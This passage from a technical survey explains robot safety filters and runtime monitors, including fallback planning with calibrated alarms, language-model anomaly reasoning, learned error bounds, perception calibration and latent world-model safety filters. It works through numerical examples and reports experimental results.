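$u_t^{\text{task}} = u_t^{\text{fallback}}$

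After that action, the robot is still on the fallback plan and has also made progress on the task. If the alarm goes off at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan, which it made while the camera was working. Otherwise, it makes a new pair of plans. Sinha and colleagues prove that if a suitable pair exists at the start, one exists at every later step until the alarm.

This changes how the robot behaves before anything goes wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land safely, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A second controller looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, and its drone came down in the road.

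Those drone simulations assumed a perfect alarm. A real one can miss a failure, so Sinha and colleagues calibrated theirs with a version of conformal prediction. They used only the first camera failure in each recorded run, which keeps the examples independent. With $n$ recorded failures and a chosen miss rate $\delta$, the robot stays safe for a whole run with probability at least

$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{n+1}$

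Limiting the total risk to 10% requires at least 10 recorded failures, and limiting it to 1% requires at least 100. With fewer, the monitor can meet the target only by always raising an alarm. If conditions differ from those in the calibration runs, the guarantee weakens by an amount that nobody can calculate without further assumptions.

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. Its network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and rain or snow could make its position estimates useless. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After calibration on 100 runs, the aircraft never left the runway in tests with the total risk set at 10%. In over 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted, the aircraft would have failed without it. The other interruptions were unnecessary but still permanent, because the method has no way to return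 to the task after an alarm.

### Giving a slow monitor time to answer

The 2023 controller needs an alarm within a single step, but some judgements, such as whether an unfamiliar object on a landing pad is dangerous, take much longer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that splits the job between a fast detector and a slow one.

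The fast detector turns a short description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent meaning. It compares this with embeddings from earlier normal flights. If none are similar, it raises an alarm. A larger language model then receives the description and chooses whether to continue the flight or use one of several fallbacks.

Sinha and colleagues timed each computation using a drone's onboard computer, querying the larger models over a network. Their average times show how much the choice of model matters for the cart. The last column gives the highest speed the cart could hold for the whole delay, starting 1.5 metres from the wall, and still stop in time.

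| Computation | Delay (s) | Distance covered at 2 m/s (m) | Highest safe speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Object detector and small language model | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.35 |
| Mistral, a mid-sized language model | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 3.10 | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.88 | 37.8 | 0.08 |

These times date from 2024, but any model that writes out its reasoning will be slower than one that only computes an embedding. A cart that waited for GPT-4 before every decision would have to move very slowly. AESOP lets the robot move at normal speed until the fast detector finds something unusual.

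After an alarm, the robot must keep every fallback available until the slow model responds. AESOP's planner therefore computes one plan for each fallback and forces all the plans to share their first $K$ steps, where $K$ steps is the longest the slow model may take. The robot follows these shared steps while it waits, and can still reach every fallback when they end. In practice, the robot usually slows down, because a slower robot can still go to more places. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the robot resumes its task.

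In 500 simulated drone deliveries, Sinha and colleagues allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer. They compared AESOP with the 2023 method, which did not account for this delay, and with a planner that searched for an escape only after the decision. The table shows the share of flights that reached the landing area the language model had chosen.

| Planner | Reached the chosen area |
|---|---|
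| Plans only after the danger is confirmed | 15% |
| Keeps a fallback but ignores the wait | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The gap comes from planning alone, because all three received the same kind of decision from the language model. The 100% doesn't measure whether those decisions were right. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones.

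The system flew a real drone in three kinds of test. A keyboard lying on the ground set off the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When another drone occupied the landing box, the test drone diverted to a second box, and when both boxes were full, it hovered in a holding area. These demonstrations do not give a failure rate.

The guarantee depends on the answer arriving within $K$ steps. In the first table, the two models that reason step by step take longer on average than the 1.5 seconds allowed in the simulation, and some answers can take longer than the average. Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the robot should do if the time runs out. Their proof also assumes that the robot moves exactly as its model predicts, without the wind and sensor errors that the 2023 controller allowed for.

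### An alarm fitted to its fallback

For a walking humanoid, a recovery set is hard to write down, and so is a plan for reaching it, because whether the robot can regain its balance depends on dozens of joints and on how each foot meets the floor. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing balancing policy and trains a network to predict whether that policy could still restore the robot's balance. The network outputs a score for how close to steady standing the policy is likely to bring the robot within the next three seconds.

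The training data must include states on the edge of falling, which a robot rarely visits when it walks normally. To find them, Feng and colleagues trained an explorer that pushes a simulated humanoid and shifts its hips. The explorer steers the robot toward states where the network is uncertain and away from those where a fall is already near certain. Placing the robot in random poses is unreliable because its feet may end up inside the floor, and the simulator then produces meaningless results. The researchers ran the balancing policy from the new states, added the outcomes to the data and repeated the process for 30 rounds. On a difficult set of pushes, the network then correctly identified 89% of recoverable states, up from 67%.

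The network could be confidently wrong in states that remain unexplored. To detect these states, the monitor applies a version of RND, the copying test for unfamiliar data, to the recoverability score. The robot switches from its walking policy to the balancing policy if the score is too low or the copying error is too large.

Feng and colleagues tested the switch in simulation using a healthy walking policy and one they had degraded with sensor noise and blackouts. They ran 4,096 trials in each setting, and each push lasted a random time up to the stated maximum.

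| Walking policy | Longest push (s) | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.30 | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | none | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor helped most when the walking policy was bad, largely because the balancing policy was in control much of the time. With the healthy policy, the monitor raised an alarm before every fall but prevented only about a quarter of the falls under the longest pushes. Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining falls mainly to their simulation, which randomly varies friction, body mass and sensor noise. At least 8% of those trials also included an unnecessary switch to the balancing policy, which may be acceptable when the interruption is a brief pause to regain balance.

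Under the hardest pushes, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a confident prediction of a fall and the torso hitting the ground. That might be long enough for another fallback to soften the landing. The thresholds have no statistical guarantee because Feng and colleagues did not calibrate them. They also demonstrated the method on a real Unitree G1 but did not measure how often it fell.

### Handing control back

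In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. This is safe, but the robot never finishes its task. Returning control as soon as the danger has passed can cause chatter, as it did with the cart's brakes.

Phan and colleagues therefore make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. One version simulates the task policy some time ahead and returns control only if no new switch would occur. With a long enough simulation, the cart's policy of always holding its speed would not get control back while the cart faced the wall. A simpler version waits until the robot is a set distance inside the boundary. In their tests, the exact settings made little difference.

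Even then, the policy may repeat the mistake that caused the alarm. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models that reach for the place where an object was during training, although their internal features encode its true position. ProbeAct detects an empty grasp when the gripper closes completely or rises without the object. After a first failure, it pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. After a second failure in the same place, it puts a control barrier function around that place, so the policy has to go elsewhere. This raised the success rate of the OpenVLA-OFT model on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark from 69.6% to 74.1%. The gain was larger when the robot started in an unusual pose (from 31.9% to 40.3%) and almost zero when only the background changed.

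An override can also leave the robot in a state that its policy can't handle. A policy trained to imitate people learns how to act in the states that appear in their demonstrations. If a safety filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid a hand, the arm may end up somewhere that no demonstration covers, and the policy will not have learned how to continue from there.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping the arm on the path the policy chose. Its path-consistent filter can only slow or stop the arm. The filter turns the policy's next few actions into a smooth path. Then, up to 1,000 times a second, it checks whether the arm could continue a little further and still brake along the path before a person could reach it. If the check fails, the arm follows the last braking motion that passed. The policy receives camera images and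 joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are much the same whether the arm has slowed down or is moving normally.

Römer and colleagues compared this filter with one based on a control barrier function, which steers the arm away from danger. In a real task, the arm sorted blocks while a person reached in to take some of them. It succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with the path-consistent filter and in 43% with the barrier function. Plots of the arm's movements showed that the barrier function often pushed it into regions the demonstrations did not cover. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the average success rate was 69% with the path-consistent filter and 4% with the barrier function. Without a filter, the same controller averaged 70%, so braking barely lowered the success rate.

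Across all the real experiments, which included taking blocks from a hand and feeding a printed face, the success rate averaged 80% with the path-consistent filter and 79% without it. The arm violated the safety limits 56% of the time without the filter and never with it. These violations include moments when a harmful collision was possible, even if none happened. The formal guarantee assumes limits on how fast people can move and on the sensors' error in measuring their position.

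Braking works because people usually move out of the way, but if a box is on the chosen path, the arm will stop in front of it and stay there. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the path-consistent filter, instead lets a barrier function steer the arm around such obstacles and changes the training data. People demonstrated the task along several routes, such as curving to the left or right, without increasing the total number of demonstrations. After a detour, the arm was then more likely to be in a position that the demonstrations covered. On a real arm, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from zero to as much as 90%.

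Huang and colleagues prove that extra demonstrations bring the training data closer to the states the filtered robot will encounter, provided that they resemble those states more than the original demonstrations do. Nobody can check that condition when collecting the data, because the states depend on the finished policy, the filter and the obstacles. Varying the route is a sensible guess for collision avoidance, but it may not help when the filter overrides the robot for another reason, such as to limit force.

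Another option is to train the policy with the filter in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains each policy by reinforcement learning behind the same filter it will use in operation, so that it learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Phan and colleagues had found a risk in this kind of training. They taught policies to balance a pendulum while a backup replaced every dangerous action, and the policies learned only from the replacement actions. When they tested the policies without the backup, all 1,000 test runs contained a dangerous action. Policies penalised for each dangerous action produced none. A policy trained behind a filter may therefore depend on it, and engineers who later remove or loosen the filter would have to test the policy again.

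## Using learned error bounds inside the safety calculation

A learned model can estimate how far off its predictions may be. This gives the controller more information than an alarm, which is either on or off, and the safety calculation can use it at every step, before anything looks wrong. The estimate defines a range of possible behaviour, and the controller plans for the worst case within that range. The method suits robots that can measure their own position and speed, because engineers can compare each prediction with what happened next.

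The cart is again 1.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. Suppose engineers have estimated its braking from a few test stops, which give 2.0 metres per second squared with a standard deviation of 0.4. If they plan for two standard deviations below the estimate, they must assume braking of only 1.2:

$V = 1.5 - \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1.2} = -0.17$ metres

The filter brakes at once, and would have started 17 centimetres earlier if it had been in control. The cart will most likely stop well short of the wall, with half a metre to spare if the estimate is right, but the filter has to use the lower bound. After more test stops, the standard deviation of the estimate falls to 0.1, the lower bound rises to 1.8, and the margin becomes 0.39 metres. The filter now lets the cart continue, even though the brakes have not changed.

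| Standard deviation | Braking assumed | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) | Highest safe speed at 1.5 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.67 | −0.17 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.11 | 0.39 | 2.32 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.45 |

More data therefore lets the robot move more freely, but with diminishing returns. If the test stops are independent measurements of one fixed quantity, cutting the standard deviation to a quarter takes sixteen times as many stops. More data will not remove any aleatoric uncertainty, such as braking that varies from stop to stop.

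A robot can also act to collect the data it needs. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for arms that handle objects of unknown weight and friction. When the uncertainty is too large to approve a plan, the arm may first make a safe probing movement to reduce it. The filter averages the danger over the possible weights and frictions, so an unlikely but very heavy box adds little to the average, whereas the cart's filter uses the worst case in its range.

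A bound that is too narrow removes the protection without any visible sign. Suppose the floor near the wall is damp and the cart can brake there at only 1.5 metres per second squared. With the bound of 1.8, the filter lets the cart hold its speed until it is 1.11 metres from the wall, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.8 metres per second. With the older, wider bound of 1.2, the cart would have started braking at 1.67 metres and stopped 33 centimetres short. The extra test stops used to narrow the bound made the cart less safe because they all took place on dry floor.

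### A bound that the robot keeps checking

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, dealt with both the learning of the bound and the risk that it is wrong. Their paper, which later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, is the founding example of this approach. Their robot was a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that learned to fly up and down by trial and error without hitting the floor or the ceiling. The method has five steps:

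1. The drone measures its acceleration and subtracts what its simple model predicted. The remainder is a measurement of everything the model leaves out, at that height and speed.
2. A Gaussian process turns these measurements into a 95% interval for the missing force at every point on a grid of heights and speeds.
3. A reachability calculation finds the safety value, with an opponent who may choose any force inside the interval for the current state.
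4. The learning controller flies the drone wherever the value is positive. At the edge of the safe set, the filter applies the safest available action. A smaller correction would satisfy the mathematics, but Fisac and colleagues wanted the extra margin in case the model was off.
5. Between recalculations, which can take seconds or minutes, an online check compares new measurements with the interval. If the probability that the interval is right at the current state drops below a threshold, the filter takes over, even deep inside the safe set.

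After the extra test stops, the cart's 95% interval for braking ran from about 1.8 to 2.2. Suppose the next few stops lower the estimate to 1.8 and leave the standard deviation at 0.1. Only half of the updated distribution now lies inside the old interval, so confidence in that interval has dropped from 95% to 50%. The check detects such a surprise because the centre of the Gaussian process's error bar moves, even though the bar does not widen.

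Fisac and colleagues also proved that the robot stays safe if the bound is correct along one contour of states with the same margin, anywhere between the robot's present state and the edge of the safe set, even if it is wrong elsewhere. For example, the cart's margin cannot fall from 0.5 metres to zero without passing through 0.3. If the bound is correct in every state where the margin is 0.3 metres, full braking at that point will prevent the margin from falling further.

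Ideally the robot would monitor the probability that such a contour exists. Computing this requires a joint probability over many states, and the numerical methods could handle only about 25 at a time. The experiments therefore used the simpler check at the current state. This guarantees only that, with at least the threshold probability, the safe action will not reduce the safety value at that moment. The robot could still become unsafe later. The 95% also applies to each state separately, so the probability that the interval is right at every state at once is lower.

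### The quadrotor flights

For the first flight, Fisac and colleagues fixed the bound by hand at 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction. The drone started in mid-air with an untrained controller that commanded no thrust. It fell until it reached the edge of the safe set, where the filter applied full thrust and left it hovering just above the floor. At first the filter overrode the controller so often that learning slowed, because the controller could not learn the effects of commands that were never carried out. After about 40 seconds the drone climbed away from the floor, and by 60 seconds it roughly followed the intended path.

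The second flight tested the learned bound. After 10 seconds of flying, the drone fitted its first Gaussian process and computed a new safe set, which was too permissive. Soon afterwards it measured forces near the edge of the learned bound. The check's confidence level fell, and the filter stopped the drone from descending, although the computed safe set allowed it. After the drone refitted the model to 20 seconds of data, the safe set lay between the cautious first one and the permissive second one, and the check did not intervene again.

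For the last test, Fisac and colleagues placed a fan on the floor and switched it on about 45 seconds into the flight. The fan blew sideways and slightly upwards at the drone, so the airflow affected the drone more as it came lower. The drone had to work harder to stay level, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way that neither its model nor its fixed bound of 2 metres per second squared covered. Without the online check, the drone followed its planned path down into the airflow and struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch near the floor, climbed, and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

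The fan flights test the check but not the learning, because the bound stayed fixed during them. Fisac and colleagues show only one flight of each kind, so failure rates can't be compared. The airflow also strengthened gradually as the drone descended, which gave the drone time to measure the change and climb. Other robots may not have that time. A cart that meets an oil patch one metre from the wall will measure the loss of braking just as accurately, but too late to stop. The drone's safety calculation also used only two quantities, height and vertical speed, which kept the Gaussian process and the reachability grid manageable.

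### Tightening the barrier condition

A control barrier function avoids the grid, and a learned error bound fits into it easily. When the robot's dynamics are uncertain, so is the rate at which the barrier $h$ changes, and its mean and standard deviation both depend on the action. Ataei and Dhiman use a version that, apart from a small fixed margin, reads

$\text{mean}[\dot h(x,u)] - c\,\text{sd}[\dot h(x,u)] \geq -\gamma\, h(x)$

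The multiplier $c$ depends on the required probability that the condition holds. If the errors follow a bell curve, $c$ is 1.28 for 90% and 2 for about 98%.

With exact brakes and $\gamma = 1$, the cart at 1.5 metres had to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more. Now suppose that whatever braking $b$ the filter commands, the cart delivers it with a standard deviation of 20%, which at full braking is the 0.4 of the first test stops. With $c = 2$ the condition becomes

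$-2 + b - 2 \times 0.2\,b \geq -0.5$, that is, $b \geq 2.5$

The brakes can deliver only 2.0, so no action satisfies the condition. With a standard deviation of 5%, the requirement falls to 1.67, and the filter can again find an action that meets it.

Such dead ends are a known weakness of the method, and they arise when the robot's model is most uncertain. When they occurred in Ataei and Dhiman's experiments, the robot first retrained its model on the same data. If that did not help, it scaled down its uncertainty estimate until some action passed the safety check. This keeps the robot moving but reduces the safety margin when it is most needed. For a cart, braking fully would be better.

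Ataei and Dhiman tested the condition on a simulated wheeled robot, a Husky, that circled a couch in a room while learning its own dynamics from scratch. They counted errors as a share of the steps at which the barrier condition was restricting the robot. When the filter ignored uncertainty, the error rate was 24.2%. The other rates depend on how the robot estimated its uncertainty and on the probability the engineers asked for:

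| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Error rate at 50% | Error rate at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimator | 21.7% | 0.9% |
| Ensemble | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Both combined (DADEE) | 4.4% | 0.3% |

In the 50% column, $c$ is zero, so the condition contains no uncertainty margin. Even so, the ensemble had far fewer errors than the filter that ignored uncertainty, while the direct estimator, which predicts with a single network, had almost as many. Much of the ensemble's advantage therefore probably comes from averaging several networks, which improves the prediction itself. The margin still helps a great deal, reducing the direct estimator's error rate from 21.7% to 0.9%.

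At the 90% setting, which tolerated errors at 10% of these steps, the robot made errors at under 1% of them with all three estimates, so the filter was much more cautious than the engineers had asked for. The guarantee also covers only one time step. A robot that satisfies the condition now may reach a state where no action satisfies it, so Ataei and Dhiman recommend adding a method that accounts for later steps.

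### Carrying uncertainty forward through a plan

Predictive filters look ahead by planning several steps at a time, but errors build up along the plan. For a robot with a single quantity to track, let $r_n$ be the largest possible distance between the planned and the real value after $n$ steps. Then

$r_{n+1} = |F|\, r_n + w_n + e_n$

Here $F$ is how much the dynamics magnify a deviation in one step, $w_n$ is the largest random disturbance, and $e_n$ accounts for the error from approximating the dynamics as linear near the plan. If each step adds 2 centimetres of uncertainty, the total after ten steps is 20 centimetres when the dynamics don't magnify deviations ($F = 1$) and 52 centimetres when $F = 1.2$. This uncertainty forms a widening tube around the planned path, and the filter requires the whole tube to stay out of the failure set.

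Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, compute such tubes from an ensemble. Their filter, UPSi, treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Aleatoric uncertainty sets the width of the tube. Epistemic uncertainty does not widen it, and instead rules out plans that pass through states where the networks disagree too much. For a single quantity, the test is

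$\frac{\text{aleatoric variance}}{\text{aleatoric variance} + \text{epistemic variance}} \geq \xi$

with a threshold $\xi$ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the experiments. Take the two networks that predicted stops after 1.0 and 1.2 metres, with an aleatoric variance of 25 square centimetres and an epistemic variance of 100. Their ratio is 0.2, so UPSi would reject any plan that relied on that prediction.

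The rule exists because a planner searches for any sequence of actions that the model predicts will be safe. If the model is wrong somewhere, the search tends to choose actions that are predicted to be safe only because of the error. An earlier ensemble-based filter, XMPSC, has no such rule.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every possible future, provided that the model is unbiased wherever the networks agree, that it does not underestimate the noise, and that engineers know how sharply the dynamics can bend. In 100,000 simulated runs of a cart balancing a pole, the system stayed inside the predicted tube, but they used a well-trained model and supplied the constants that an engineer would usually have to guess. The assumption about bias is the weakest. *Biased Dreams*, which shares an author with this work, reports ensembles of image-based world models whose disagreement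 fell while their errors grew, and the ratio test would accept such predictions.

Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified UPSi to use it while a robot learned its task. They dropped the allowance for nonlinear dynamics, checked the networks' agreement only along the centre of the tube, and let the filter break its constraints at a heavy penalty. In the drone task, the tube covered only 40% of the predicted random variation. They acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantee. UPSi still had substantially fewer safety violations than XMPSC during training, and the robots learned their tasks about as well as without a filter. The ranges below cover eight training runs.

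| Simulated task | Steps with no valid plan, XMPSC | Steps with no valid plan, UPSi | Actions UPSi changed after training | Time per decision, UPSi (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56% | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 |
| Cart and pole | 7.15% | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.68 |
| Drone | 0.65% | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10.0–25.8 |

When UPSi found no valid plan, it followed the rest of its last valid one. It altered nearly all of the drone's proposed actions, though many of the changes may have been tiny. The main obstacle is the computation time shown in the last column. A drone cannot wait ten seconds between decisions, so for now the method can protect drones only in simulation.

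### Errors in what the robot sees

All these filters assume that the robot knows where it is and where the obstacles are. Any possible perception error has to be subtracted from the cart's margin. With the better-measured brakes, that margin was 0.39 metres, so a camera that may misplace the wall by 0.40 metres uses up all of it.

Enlarging every obstacle to match the detector's errors recorded on a few drives may not keep the robot safe. The robot would take different routes around the enlarged obstacles and see them from new angles, where the detector may make different mistakes.

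In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calculated an error bound for a robot's perception that does not depend on the route the robot takes. Their robot detects chairs with a pre-trained network that draws a box around each one. They simulated 400 rooms and placed the robot's camera at up to 2,000 positions in each. For every room, they recorded the least they had to enlarge the boxes to contain the chairs in view from every position. Conformal prediction then turned these 400 numbers into one threshold. Each number already covers the worst position in its room, so the robot can use any safe planner to cross new rooms, as long as they resemble the simulated ones.

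Dixit and colleagues aimed for safety in 85% of new rooms. They calibrated to a slightly stricter target so that the 85% would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. This enlarged the box around each obstacle by 0.73 metres on every side. That could leave little free space in a furnished room, but the robot recovers most of the lost space as it moves. If the enlarged boxes from different viewpoints all contain a chair, their overlap does too, so the robot needs to avoid only the overlap.

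The tests used a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs it had not seen before. A comparison version, calibrated on the average position instead of the worst one, used an enlargement of 2 centimetres. It mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The worst-case version stayed safe in 90% of trials, and its routes were about as long. Thirty trials are enough to show a clear difference between the two versions but too few to confirm the 85% target, since 27 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

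Data spent on calibration can't also improve the detector. With 400 rooms to divide in simulation, Dixit and colleagues got the best results from an even split:

| Rooms used to improve the detector | Rooms used to calibrate it | Enlargement (m) | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 | 76% |

With only 100 rooms left for calibration, the threshold had to be so cautious that it cancelled the benefit of a better detector. The robot did not collide with anything under any of the three splits. The method assumes that obstacles do not move, so its guarantee does not cover a corridor full of people. It also does not cover a room that looks nothing like the simulated ones.

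### A margin that grows with unfamiliarity

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) addresses unfamiliar rooms by adjusting the safety margin with every sensor reading. On held-out data similar to the training data, Yun and Azizan divide each perception error by the uncertainty score for that reading and keep the largest ratio. While the robot is working, the margin is that ratio times the current uncertainty score. Conformal prediction could also choose the ratio, but they point out that its guarantee would not hold for unfamiliar readings.

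The margin $\epsilon$ then goes into the barrier condition:

$\dot h(\hat x, u) - \epsilon\,(L_1 + L_2 \lVert u \rVert) \geq -\gamma\, h(\hat x)$

Here $\hat x$ is the robot's estimate of its state, and the constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ limit how much an error in that estimate can change the other terms. Large commands $u$ require a larger safety margin than small ones, so a robot with a very uncertain state estimate tends to stand still.

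Yun and Azizan tested their filter in simulation on a small racing car with a laser scanner. The car had learned to locate round obstacles of up to half a metre in radius, but the test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. They compared an ordinary barrier filter with two versions of their own, running each 1,000 times. One version estimated uncertainty from an ensemble of five networks. The other used SCOD, which estimates a single trained network's uncertainty by comparing how it responds to a new reading with how it responded to the training data.

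| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both versions eliminated collisions, but the ensemble made the car nearly useless because its score grew far too much on new shapes to serve as a margin. Yun and Azizan report that on familiar scans, the average allowance for distance errors was about 16 centimetres with SCOD and 18 with the ensemble. On the new shapes, SCOD's allowance rose about two and a half times, to roughly 40 centimetres, while the ensemble's often rose tenfold or more, to at least 1.8 metres. The ensemble was still slightly better at telling familiar scans from unfamiliar ones.

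The SCOD version has the opposite fault, since its error interval contained the true distance only 21% of the time and the true heading only 54%. The car still avoided every collision, perhaps because most of the errors were in a harmless direction or because other cautious parts of the filter made up for them. In either case, the lack of collisions does not show that the bound would protect the car elsewhere. The result was also sensitive to tuning. Yun and Azizan left out calibration readings with unusual scores, and when they put nearly all of them back, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

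In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera walked through dense fog under a controller designed to steer it at a cube. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF. The robot had no destination in this test, so a filter that kept it from moving at all would also have prevented every collision.

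## Steering away from situations the model has not seen

The quadrotor and the racing car had safety margins in metres, calculated from quantities that engineers had chosen and could measure. An arm lifting an open bag of sweets has no such margin, because nobody can specify how far its grip is from causing a spill. Nakamura and colleagues therefore learn the state, the dynamics and the failure set from recordings, and run the safety calculation with these. They call this a latent safety filter.

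### Solving the safety problem in imagination

The world model encodes the camera images as a latent state $z$ and predicts the next one after an action $u$. A classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent state a score $g(z)$, positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. The discounted equation that gave the cart its safety value then carries over almost unchanged:

$V(z) = (1-\lambda)\, g(z) + \lambda \min\{\, g(z),\ \max_u \mathbb{E}[V(z')] \,\}$

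Here $z'$ is the next latent state that the world model predicts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its predictions. Reinforcement learning solves the equation using only imagined sequences, so training requires no spills beyond those already recorded. For the toy car, each imagined sequence started from a real recorded image and ran for only 25 steps, because longer ones risked drifting into situations the model had not learned.

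Averaging makes this weaker than the cart's calculation, which assumed the worst disturbance. Suppose an action leads to a state with value +1 nine times in ten and a state with value −1 otherwise. The average is +0.8, so the filter allows the action. Nakamura and colleagues note that the filter could use the worst of several predictions instead, which would make it more conservative.

With good data, the filter works nearly as well from images as from the exact state. The toy car's world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. The fallback policy then avoided a crash from 240 of 250 starting states where a crash was still avoidable. A policy trained in the same way on the car's exact position and heading avoided a crash from 246 of them.

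In a second simulation, failure was harder to define with an equation. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, and it could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. Over 50 starting positions, the filter cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%. In one recorded sequence, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the blocks were down by step 28. With a rival filter that estimated the probability of failure, blocks fell in 28% of runs. A stricter setting reduced this to 22% but left 70% of the tasks unfinished.

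For the real bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed a person lifting the bag and spilling. They needed a policy that would spill often, so they trained one on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Once the seal was removed, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, losing a single sweet in 3 of those. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

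### Invented safe outcomes

The same filter still worked when the bag was a different colour or a black cloth covered the table, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised all the bags as bags of sweets, but the world model had learned how only one kind moves.

Gaps in the training data can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When the toy car's world model was trained only on examples of the car going straight or turning left, the filter classified states as unsafe if escaping from them required a right turn, which restricted the car unnecessarily. In the demonstration by Seo and colleagues, the model made the opposite mistake and predicted that a car entering an unseen region would jump to a safe spot.

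Like a planner, the safety calculation is vulnerable to such errors because it picks the action with the best predicted outcome. If the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for even one action, a state where failure is unavoidable can look safe, and the fallback policy will then choose that action. Seo and colleagues measured the effect on a car whose data contained 1,000 recordings of careful driving and only 50 of random driving. The plain latent filter classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe.

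### Staying close to the data

One way to avoid invented outcomes is to keep the robot in situations that its data cover well. A density model estimates how common each combination of state and action is in the training data, and a controller could reject combinations that are too rare. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, showed that this check can fail because it ignores later steps. Suppose the minimum density allowed is 0.1. Action A has a density of 0.5, but every action available after it has a density of 0.01 or less. Action B has a density of 0.2, and so do the actions that can follow it. The controller would permit both, but a robot that takes A will have to break the limit at the next step.

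Their remedy scores an action by the lowest density the robot will have to accept from then on, if it chooses as well as it can. With the sign changed so that higher means safer, and without a discount, the score satisfies

$V(x,u) = \min\{\, \log P(x,u),\ \max_{u'} V(x',u') \,\}$

where $P$ is the density and $x'$ the next state. This is the reachability recursion with familiarity in place of distance from the failure set. Action A now scores log 0.01 and falls below the limit. In a simulation of a hopping robot, a loose limit let the robot fall over, a medium one let it hop to its goal, and a strict one kept it standing still. Standing still was familiar, but it did not get the robot anywhere.

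Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, applied the idea to robots that act from images. Their recordings contained only safe behaviour, so they generated contrasting examples by picking actions that were unlikely in the recordings and using a learned model to predict one step ahead. They then trained a network to represent a barrier function on the latent states, positive for the recorded states and negative for the predicted ones. In simulation, the share of time a robot in a room spent colliding or out of bounds fell from 46.7% to 0.3%, and the share of time a car in a corridor spent in collision fell from 81.0% to 1.6%.

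Castañeda and colleagues also tried a filter that only looked for an action an ensemble agreed on. It left the two rates at about 43% and 79% at best. This may be partly because it let the original action through whenever it found no acceptable one. Their own barrier function has no guarantee either, since training enforces the barrier conditions only at the sampled states.

Neither method uses labelled failures. A density model treats a failure as familiar if it is common in the training data, and a method that learns a barrier from safe recordings cannot use recordings of spills.

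### UNISafe step by step

Seo and colleagues treat unfamiliar situations as a second kind of failure, alongside the labelled failures. Their method, UNISafe, trains five small networks (ten for the toy car) to predict the next latent state of an already trained world model. Each network outputs a mean and a spread. An ensemble of full world models would take far more computation, and it gave less reliable estimates in their tests.

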